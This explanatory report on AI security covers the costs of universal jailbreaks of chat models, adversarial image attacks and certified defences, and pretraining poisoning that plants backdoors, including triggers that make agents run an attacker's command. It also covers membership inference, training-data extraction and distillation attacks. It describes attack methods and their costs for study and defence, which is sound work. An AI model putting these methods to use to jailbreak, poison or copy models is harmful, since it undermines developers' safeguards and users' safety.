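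FAR.AI also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the strong results weren't confined to the newest releases. Newer models also didn't always do better than older ones. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

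Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to ensure that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably elicits usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately low, so a model that fails it is behind the state of the art.

### How FAR.AI works out the price

The $58 for Grok is an average, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each model's average by its number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it.

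Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who takes combinations in random order and tests each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker tests the combination on 103 requests in all, and stops at the first combination that passes the 75 percent bar. The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation, and gives the attacker an 80 percent chance of recognising a combination whose true success rate is 85 percent and a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting one whose true rate is only 75 percent.

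The estimate multiplies four quantities:

cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried per success × correction for duplicates

Take some invented round numbers. A request costs 10 cents, and one combination in ten passes the first screen. Every combination then needs eight requests and one in ten needs 95 more, an average of 17.5. If one combination in 50 is universal, the attacker tries 50 on average, and the search costs 50 × 17.5 × 10 cents, or $87.50. (FAR.AI's own calculation also gives less weight to combinations that only just seem to work.)

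The correction for duplicates accounts for the possibility that ten working jailbreaks are versions of one idea. FAR.AI measures the overlap between each pair of combinations by dividing the number of building blocks both contain by the number at least one contains, ignoring any block common to all the combinations. For n equally reliable jailbreaks with an average overlap of r, the correction factor is 1 + (n − 1)r. For ten jailbreaks, it ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical. An average overlap of 0.2 gives a factor of 2.8, which would raise the $87.50 to $245.

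It's not obvious that the cost of an attack should include this correction. Someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's collection needs only one working combination, so it doesn't matter whether the working ones resemble one another. The correction makes more sense for attackers who have to come up with their own combinations. It is also useful to developers, because a single fix may stop ten versions of the same idea.

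On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology. The method can also change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but that figure is a plain average. On the fuller estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The announcement also says that a $58 attack worked "across every domain we tested", but the technical results for biology contradict this.

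An attacker who skipped the first screen would pay much more, $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI varied this and other assumptions, and the models' ranking by cost never changed, so the ranking is much more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

### Why no successes gives only a lower bound

When a search finds nothing, the formula divides by zero and the estimated cost is infinite. FAR.AI instead estimates how common universal jailbreaks could be without its search finding any. If a share f of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be about e^(−1000f), which falls to 5 percent when f is 0.3 percent. FAR.AI can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than three combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average, at an estimated cost of about $14,200.

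The true cost could be far higher, because the search would probably also have found nothing if only one combination in a million worked, or if none did. The bound is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 figure wherever it found nothing, including for Grok in biology, although the models cost different amounts to run. The figure looks too high for Grok, because the whole random search of Grok cost about $3,700, so trying a third of the combinations should cost about $1,200. The $14,200 seems to be a common ceiling, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

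This also affects the headline claim that costs vary "more than a hundredfold", which compares a lower bound for the strong models with a plain average for Grok. With the fuller estimates, the ratio exceeds 100 only for Grok's chemical results and its radiological and nuclear results. The true gap could be larger, because the strong models may cost far more to break than the lower bound.

### What the price leaves out

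The test's most important omission is adaptive attacks. Each needs its own search against a live model, which FAR.AI judged too expensive to repeat across so many combinations and goals. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. But Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to stall against the strongest models, where adaptive ones can be especially effective. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's bound doesn't rule out that an adaptive attack could break them for less than $14,000.

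The automated grader also missed 23.6 percent of the true successes and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes, based on 600 answers that FAR.AI had people label. If it missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score only about 76 percent, just above the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so the same jailbreak would score about 67 percent and fall below the threshold. This may partly explain why no universal jailbreaks were found in biology.

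The misses can't be spread evenly, though. In explosives the grader overlooked 27 percent of successes, which, if spread evenly, would also put a perfect jailbreak just below the bar, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks there. Strong attacks probably produce answers that are easier to recognise. It's unclear how often the grader misses successes against the strongest models, because the labelled sample contained no true successes against Claude or GPT models. FAR.AI is probably right that the errors don't change the ranking of the models, but because of them the weak ones may cost less to break than it estimates.

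FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model less capable, which would make its answers less useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappears as models improve, so relying on it would be unwise.

The price also applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. It covers the model provider's charges but not building the toolkit, the expert's time or the cost of replacing closed accounts. A beginner starting from nothing would spend more, although FAR.AI says some building blocks take only about fifteen minutes to find online. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

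Many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak. Someone who wants one answer can stop after one successful attempt and has no reason to test a method on 103 requests. Proving reliability accounts for much of FAR.AI's cost estimate. Raising the reliability threshold from 60 to 90 percent lowers the estimate, because it takes fewer tests to confirm that a nearly perfect jailbreak meets a high threshold.

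Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a $300,000 prize fund for people who break leading models. That is what a sponsor will pay for a large number of attacks, but it doesn't show what one attack costs, since many contestants are not paid.

None of these measures covers how much harm a successful attack could do. A grading scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is meant to do so. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

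FAR.AI planned to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results. Gray Swan has published more recent figures for the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works. The chance was 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. It was 5.7 and 6.2 percent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because they don't show how quickly success rises with more attempts or how many requests one working method would cover.

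## Altered images: defences with and without proof

Defences against altered images are easier to test than defences for chatbots, because the tests require fewer judgement calls. Researchers have proved that some of these defences work.

### How an attacker finds the change

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the scores favour a wrong label. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss.

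The attacker also wants the picture to look the same to people, so researchers limit the change. The usual limit for small pictures is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

where δ lists the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. Computers usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so no value may move by more than eight steps.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out the standard attack. It starts from a random change within the limit and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then trims any change that has grown beyond 8/255, recalculates the gradient and repeats. One round is

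new δ = trim(δ + α × sign(gradient))

where α is the size of the step and "sign" keeps only the direction for each value. Bartoldson and colleagues used steps of 2/255, with ten rounds per picture in training and 40 in most of their tests.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In a hypothetical model, changing any value changes the score for "cat" by a tenth as much, in the same direction for some values and the opposite direction for others. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255, each in the harmful direction, lowers the score by about 9.6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by less than 0.2. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still have no resistance to an attacker.

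### Training on attacked pictures

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017, as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f_θ the model with parameters θ, and L the loss. The inner part looks for the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part looks for the parameters that do best against those changes. In practice, training repeats three steps:

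1. Take a batch of pictures and run the gradient attack on each, against the model as it currently stands.
2. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, with their correct labels.
3. Take the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the model has changed and the old attacks may no longer work.

The attack in the first step finds a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one, so training against it doesn't prove that the model is robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten rounds of attack per picture, a training step takes about nine times the usual computation.

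RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by accuracy under the AutoAttack suite. Its main category uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

| | Right on unaltered pictures | Right on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0% |
| Madry's model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defended model, from Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
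| People, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate | Not measured on the full set | About 90% |

Most of the improvement came before 2024. The same model still topped the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, also ranks it first.

MeanSparse, a later entry, modifies the leading model by suppressing small variations in its internal signals. It scored higher than the original model under AutoAttack, at 75.28 percent, but an attack that worked around the added step cut this to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original model's score. The 75.28 percent figure still appears, for instance in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), so the "best known" column on RobustBench is a better guide than the AutoAttack column.

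Bunzel's paper examines how much this protection lowers ordinary accuracy. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures right, or about one mistake in 200, while the best defended model makes about one in 16. Across the 98 defended models in this category, ordinary accuracy averages 12 percentage points below the best undefended model and 7.6 points below undefended models of the same or a similar design. The second figure is a fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because some of the 12-point gap comes from older or smaller designs.

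Defended models do worse on harder image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RobustBench's best model classifies 42.66 percent of images correctly under attack and 75.22 percent otherwise. On ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in a thousand classes, Bunzel's average for 30 defended models is 46.69 percent under attack, even though the attacker is allowed only half as large a change.

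### How well people do

People don't classify every attacked picture correctly either. Three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model had misclassified. Their average accuracy was about 64 percent, roughly 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have got the other 7,371 pictures right, the team estimates human accuracy at 90.46 percent.

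That assumption favours people, and three researchers are a very small sample. But flawed pictures explain much of the shortfall from 100 percent. At this resolution a change of 8/255 can blur an object or turn it into another, and the team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. Without those, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent. The gap is about 17 points with or without the flawed pictures, so they don't explain why the model does worse than people.

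More computing alone probably won't close this gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computing helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with present methods would take about 10^30 calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. An extrapolation that long could be off by a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the task would still take about a million times as many calculations as their best model needed.

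### Proving that no small change works

When one attack fails, another may still succeed. To prove that none will, a program can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Each pixel value may lie anywhere within 8/255 of the original, and the program works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could then produce. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest for every other label, no attack within the limit can succeed.

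The ranges grow at every layer because the calculation allows combinations of values that can't occur together. By the last layer they usually overlap and prove nothing. More precise methods exist but can be extremely slow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that one such method, run on the paper's adversarially trained networks, proved nothing about any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each.

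Designers therefore train networks to be easy to verify. Melis and colleagues train one to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked pictures while keeping its ranges narrow. On CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 limit, their network is provably right on 35.84 percent of pictures. SortNet, an earlier network with a specialised design, reaches 40.39 percent. Both get only a little over half of unaltered pictures right.

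Nearly all the loss behind these low figures comes from making the network simple enough to verify, and very little comes from the proofs. Under AutoAttack, Melis's network classifies 36.69 percent of pictures correctly, less than one point above what the proof guarantees. The teacher, which nobody can verify, classifies 73.55 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, against the student's 53.69 percent.

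### Randomised smoothing, with one certificate worked out

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. The vote therefore can't change much, whatever the classifier does, and the method doesn't need to look inside the network.

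Cohen and colleagues turned this into an exact guarantee. The label stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The runner-up can have at most the remaining share, 1 − p_A, and in that case the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

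If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least 90 percent of the noisy copies are labelled "horse", the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64, because 90 percent of the area under a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The worst classifier consistent with that 90 percent has a flat boundary between "horse" and everything else, perpendicular to the attacker's path. For that classifier, the share of copies labelled "horse" falls to 74 percent at a distance of 0.32 and to 50 percent at 0.64, where the majority label can change.

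Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, the attacker can change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a standard ImageNet picture, which has about 150,000 values, each value changes by less than half a step.

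In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so a program estimates it from a sample. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and accept up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certificate is wrong. With those settings, about 91 percent of the copies must agree before the program can certify that p_A is at least 90 percent.

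Noise strong enough to give a useful radius also makes pictures hard to classify. Hedayatnia and colleagues, like several teams before them, first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. They then train the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, they certify 74 percent of pictures, compared with 49 percent for Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

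Certifying a picture can take too long for uses such as a self-driving car recognising a stop sign. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 minutes per ImageNet picture for plain smoothing and 26 minutes for an earlier method that uses a diffusion model.

A faster kind of proof relies on a limit to how much a network can magnify any change. If a score can't move by more than K times the change in the picture, a label that wins by a wide margin is safe from small changes. But the limits for the layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change give a K of 1,024, which makes the guarantee almost useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds its network only from operations that never increase distances, which keeps K at 1. The proof then needs no noisy copies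 and has no chance of error, and the design works with up to two billion parameters.

| Source of the result | Pictures | Change covered | Provably right | Right on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
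| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Every value by 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Every value by 8/255 | 35.8% | 53.7% |

The 64 percent comes from only 100 pictures, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 55 to 73 percent. The result may not be a record, since Emmanouilidis and colleagues list DensePure, an older and slower method, at 67 percent.

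Emmanouilidis and colleagues also present their own method, which reaches 78.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at distance 0.5, compared with 62.8 percent for Hedayatnia and colleagues. But the certificates from Emmanouilidis and colleagues depend on how much an image encoder can magnify a change, which they estimate rather than prove. If the estimate is too low for a picture, the guarantee for that picture fails, so the method is not yet a certified defence in the strict sense.

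The higher CIFAR-10 figures are also easy to misread. RobustBench's attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, which allows a total Euclidean distance of 1.74. That is about four times the largest distance in Hu's CIFAR-10 results, 0.42, so a certificate for that distance gives little assurance against the leaderboard's attacker.

### What the proofs leave open

All these certificates cover small total changes to pixel values, and many easy ways to alter a picture make larger ones. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers less than 1 percent of an ImageNet picture. If it changes each value beneath it by 30 percent of the brightness range, the distance from the original picture is about 10, or 16 times the radius in the worked example. A slight rotation changes nearly every value. If the typical change is 5 percent of the range, the distance is about 19. A person would hardly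 notice the rotation, but a certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover it.

The share of pictures the proofs cover also falls quickly as the permitted change grows. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 74 percent of ImageNet pictures at distance 0.5, 40 percent at 2.0 and 29 percent at 3.0. Even a distance of 3.0 is only enough to turn nine pixel values from black to full brightness. No certificate can cover unlimited changes, because an attacker could then replace the picture with one that should get a different label.

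Models trained against one kind of small change may still be weak against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all defended against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value. It attacked them under that limit and under two other measures of a change's size, and reports finding worst-case failures that the standard test misses.

A physical object, such as the taped stop sign, combines these problems, because the camera's angle, the distance and the light also change the rest of the picture. The attacker's job is harder, since the tape has to work from many positions. But a limit on pixel changes doesn't describe what the attacker can do. Some researchers now try to prove resistance to changes in the scene itself. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 method, COMMIT, for certifying systems that combine several sensors, as self-driving cars do.

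Chat models that accept pictures are further still from a proof. Rando and colleagues point out why limits made sense for classifiers in the first place. Swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so the altered picture had to stay close to the original. A harmful answer from a chat model is harmful whatever picture produced it, and the attacker is free to send any picture at all. (Pictures can also carry prompt injections.)

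Small changes to pictures can affect chat models too, even if the changes weren't designed for those models. In Bartoldson's study, OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled 44 percent of 2,629 pictures correctly, compared with 64 percent for the three people who labelled the same pictures. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 is now an old model and the study doesn't report its score on the unaltered versions. Developers can apply adversarial training to the part of a chat model that reads pictures, and one example is the encoder that Emmanouilidis and colleagues started from. But this training addresses only small changes, and a user attempting a jailbreak can make larger ones.

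### Whether tiny changes matter

Critics of this research say, largely correctly, that real attackers seldom use tiny changes. An attacker who can put tape on a sign, cover part of a picture or upload a different one has no reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255, and the strongest pixel attacks need the model's parameters. Schulhoff found no real attack that used a taped sign, which suggests that even the cruder methods are rare, at least against cars.

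Rando and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient, and that researchers have still not achieved it. An attacker who can make any change can also make a small one, so a model that is vulnerable to small changes is also vulnerable when changes are unrestricted. Small changes are also the simplest case to study, so if the best model still misclassifies a quarter of small photographs when they are attacked, there is little reason to expect quick success on harder problems.

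The reply is convincing about the state of the science, but "necessary" goes too far as a claim about particular products. An attacker using tape can't adjust 3,072 pixel values individually, so a car's vision system could be safe from that attacker and still score zero on RobustBench. The small-change test matters directly when attackers control the exact file and need it to look normal, such as when they want a banned picture to pass an automatic filter but still be recognisable to people. For other uses, the test mainly shows how well anyone understands the problem, and buyers should ask for tests with the changes their own attackers could make.

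Defences for photographs therefore don't meet even the easiest standard, withstanding known attacks. AutoAttack, which is public, changes the best defended model's answer from right to wrong on about 20 in every 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker who has the parameters needs little compute, since an attack on one picture takes only dozens of passes through the model. Attacks are harder without the parameters, but that protection depends on secrecy, so open-weight models don't have it. Proofs do hold for some photographs, but only within limits so tight that they don't cover a small patch.

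Handwritten digits are the exception, because the problem is close to solved for small changes to each pixel. Melis and colleagues prove that their network correctly classifies 98.53 percent of test digits when no pixel may change by more than a tenth of the brightness range. It correctly classifies 99.25 percent of unaltered digits. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as an added pen stroke.

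## Poisoned training data and attacks on privacy

Taping over a stop sign is an attack on a finished model. Poisoning starts earlier, with the material the model will learn from.

### Planted triggers

Large language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there that link a trigger, such as an odd phrase, to some behaviour. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the planted behaviour.

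Researchers used to measure the threat of data poisoning by the share of training data that was poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. But 0.1 percent of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text for an attacker to supply, so bigger models looked safer.

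*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A hundred weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

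The planted trigger made the model write gibberish, which is harmless. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it before post-training, whereas a trigger that unlocks harmful answers can't be tested meaningfully until a model has learned to refuse them. They tested that kind of trigger separately by poisoning the examples used to fine-tune two finished models. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But they didn't test whether a trigger planted in the original training data would survive post-training.

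Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, not the Hu team that built LipNeXt) have since tested this with a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text for three sizes of model, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 percent. With a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the largest agent's figure was 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the agents behaved normally and did about as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned ones.

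Hu's 0.1 percent came to about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried cutting the poison to roughly 500,000 tokens, again counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries worked. The rare string then worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with 20 percent in a matching run with the full amount. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple trick in a raw model, but there's little evidence yet that so few can make a finished agent dangerous.

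Poison without a trigger seems to fade more during post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 percent poison, their largest model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did before post-training, and 2.6 points more often after clean post-training. Larger models also kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of Hu's result. Perhaps ordinary training conversations correct a general bias but not a triggered behaviour, because they never contain the trigger.

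### Why filtering is not enough

The obvious defence is to remove poison before training. To test how well standard filters do this, Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. Pages whose extracted text included a poisoned comment passed 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for pages with ordinary comments. The filters therefore stopped most of the poison mainly because they reject most such pages, poisoned or not.

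Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13 percent of attempts would reach the training data, after allowing for the many pages without a comment section and for some comments being lost in text extraction. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. But the researchers didn't post to real sites, some of which would have blocked them. Propagandists already publish on this scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from a pro-Kremlin network are in Common Crawl, a web archive from which developers take much of their training text.

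Better filters could treat comments separately or favour sources of known origin, though they would lose some useful text. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter and 250 are enough for an attack to work, the filter must catch more than 97.5 percent of them. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that some methods of removing a trigger after training slow down every answer, while others risk deleting parameters that the model needs or require a clean model for comparison. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each command before it runs, which can work whatever the trigger is.

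Small classifiers can have a certified defence against poisoning. The developer splits the data into non-overlapping parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that each poisoned document can corrupt only one vote. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents this way would take more than 500 models, which is infeasible for a large language model. Developers of large language models therefore rely on screening that was not designed to find poison, and some published attacks would probably get through it.

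### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be sensitive in itself, for example if all the records came from patients at one clinic. A model usually predicts text it trained on a little better than similar text it didn't train on. The attacker compares how well the model predicts the record with how well models trained without that record predict it, and takes an unusually good prediction as a sign of membership.

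The best defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

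To achieve this, developers calculate the adjustment that each record would make to the model during training and shrink any that exceed a fixed size. They then sum the adjustments for a batch of records and add enough random noise to hide the largest contribution a single record could make.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to an ε of 2. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data can become at most 88 percent sure (7.4 ÷ 8.4). Attackers seldom start from even odds, and they end up less sure when few of the people they test were in the data. If 100 out of 10,000 people were in the data and the attacker accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the attack will wrongly name about 99 people and correctly name at most about seven. With an ε of 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee alone provides very little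 protection.

The bound holds against every possible attack, even if the attacker has all the model's parameters. But it applies to a single record, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If someone's details appear in three sequences, the ratio can rise to e⁶, or about 400. Differential privacy doesn't solve poisoning because the bound also grows with the number of poisoned documents. For 250 documents it is at least e⁵⁰⁰, which is too loose to rule anything out.

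The main drawback of private training is lower accuracy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes its model as the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start, and acknowledges that it is still less useful than ordinary models. In Google's published results, it scored about 11 percent on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with about 40 percent for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a set of hard science questions, it scored about 26 percent, barely better than guessing, while Gemma 3 scored 38 percent. Google judged it roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

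Factual knowledge probably suffers so much because the method limits what a model can learn from any one text, and a rare fact may appear in only a few texts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related problem, private models' tendency to make up facts.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by training on public text in the ordinary way and using differential privacy only for confidential data added later. Tramèr and two colleagues objected in 2024 that text on the public web can be private too, and that differential privacy's guarantee doesn't cover it when used this way.

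Membership inference therefore has a provable defence, but developers of leading chatbots don't appear to use it for their main training. The sheer amount of training data gives some protection, because a document that appears once among trillions of tokens has little effect on the model. Published attacks on such data have often done little better than guessing. The risk is greater for a small fine-tuning dataset, since the model may be trained on each record several times.

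### Recovering the training data itself

Models also memorise some passages of their training data, especially ones that appear many times, and an attacker can sometimes get a model to repeat them. In 2023 a team led by Nasr spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text, some containing personal details.

Differential privacy protects much better against extraction of training data than against membership inference. Suppose one training document contains a random six-digit code that appears nowhere else. Someone without access to the model would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. With an ε of 2, access to the model can raise that to about seven in a million. The same guarantee let an attacker become 88 percent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the chance of guessing the code stays tiny because there are so many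 possible codes. In Google's tests, VaultGemma reproduced no training passages, exactly or approximately.

The loss of accuracy is the same as before, so most developers use measures that reduce accuracy less. They remove duplicates from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for memorised text, and block answers that match it. None of these gives a guarantee. For instance, a filter for exact copies misses a passage with a few words changed. There is thus a proven defence against data extraction, but few developers of large models use it, and the common defences mainly stop the attacks their designers anticipated.

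### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy the model's abilities through distillation, which the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) defined in US Senate testimony as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, but Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls the practice an industry standard that has always been a grey area. The newsletter's author has worked on models distilled partly from closed ones.

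Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warned of such campaigns, named six Chinese companies and asserted that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

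A single request in such a campaign can look just like a customer's. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts and ban whole networks. OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

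Companies also protect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which is especially valuable for training. Attackers had edited conversation histories to make a model repeat its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic stopped new accounts from making such edits with its latest models. OpenAI discards the reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, and scans what its models send to outside tools. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that attempts to extract reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

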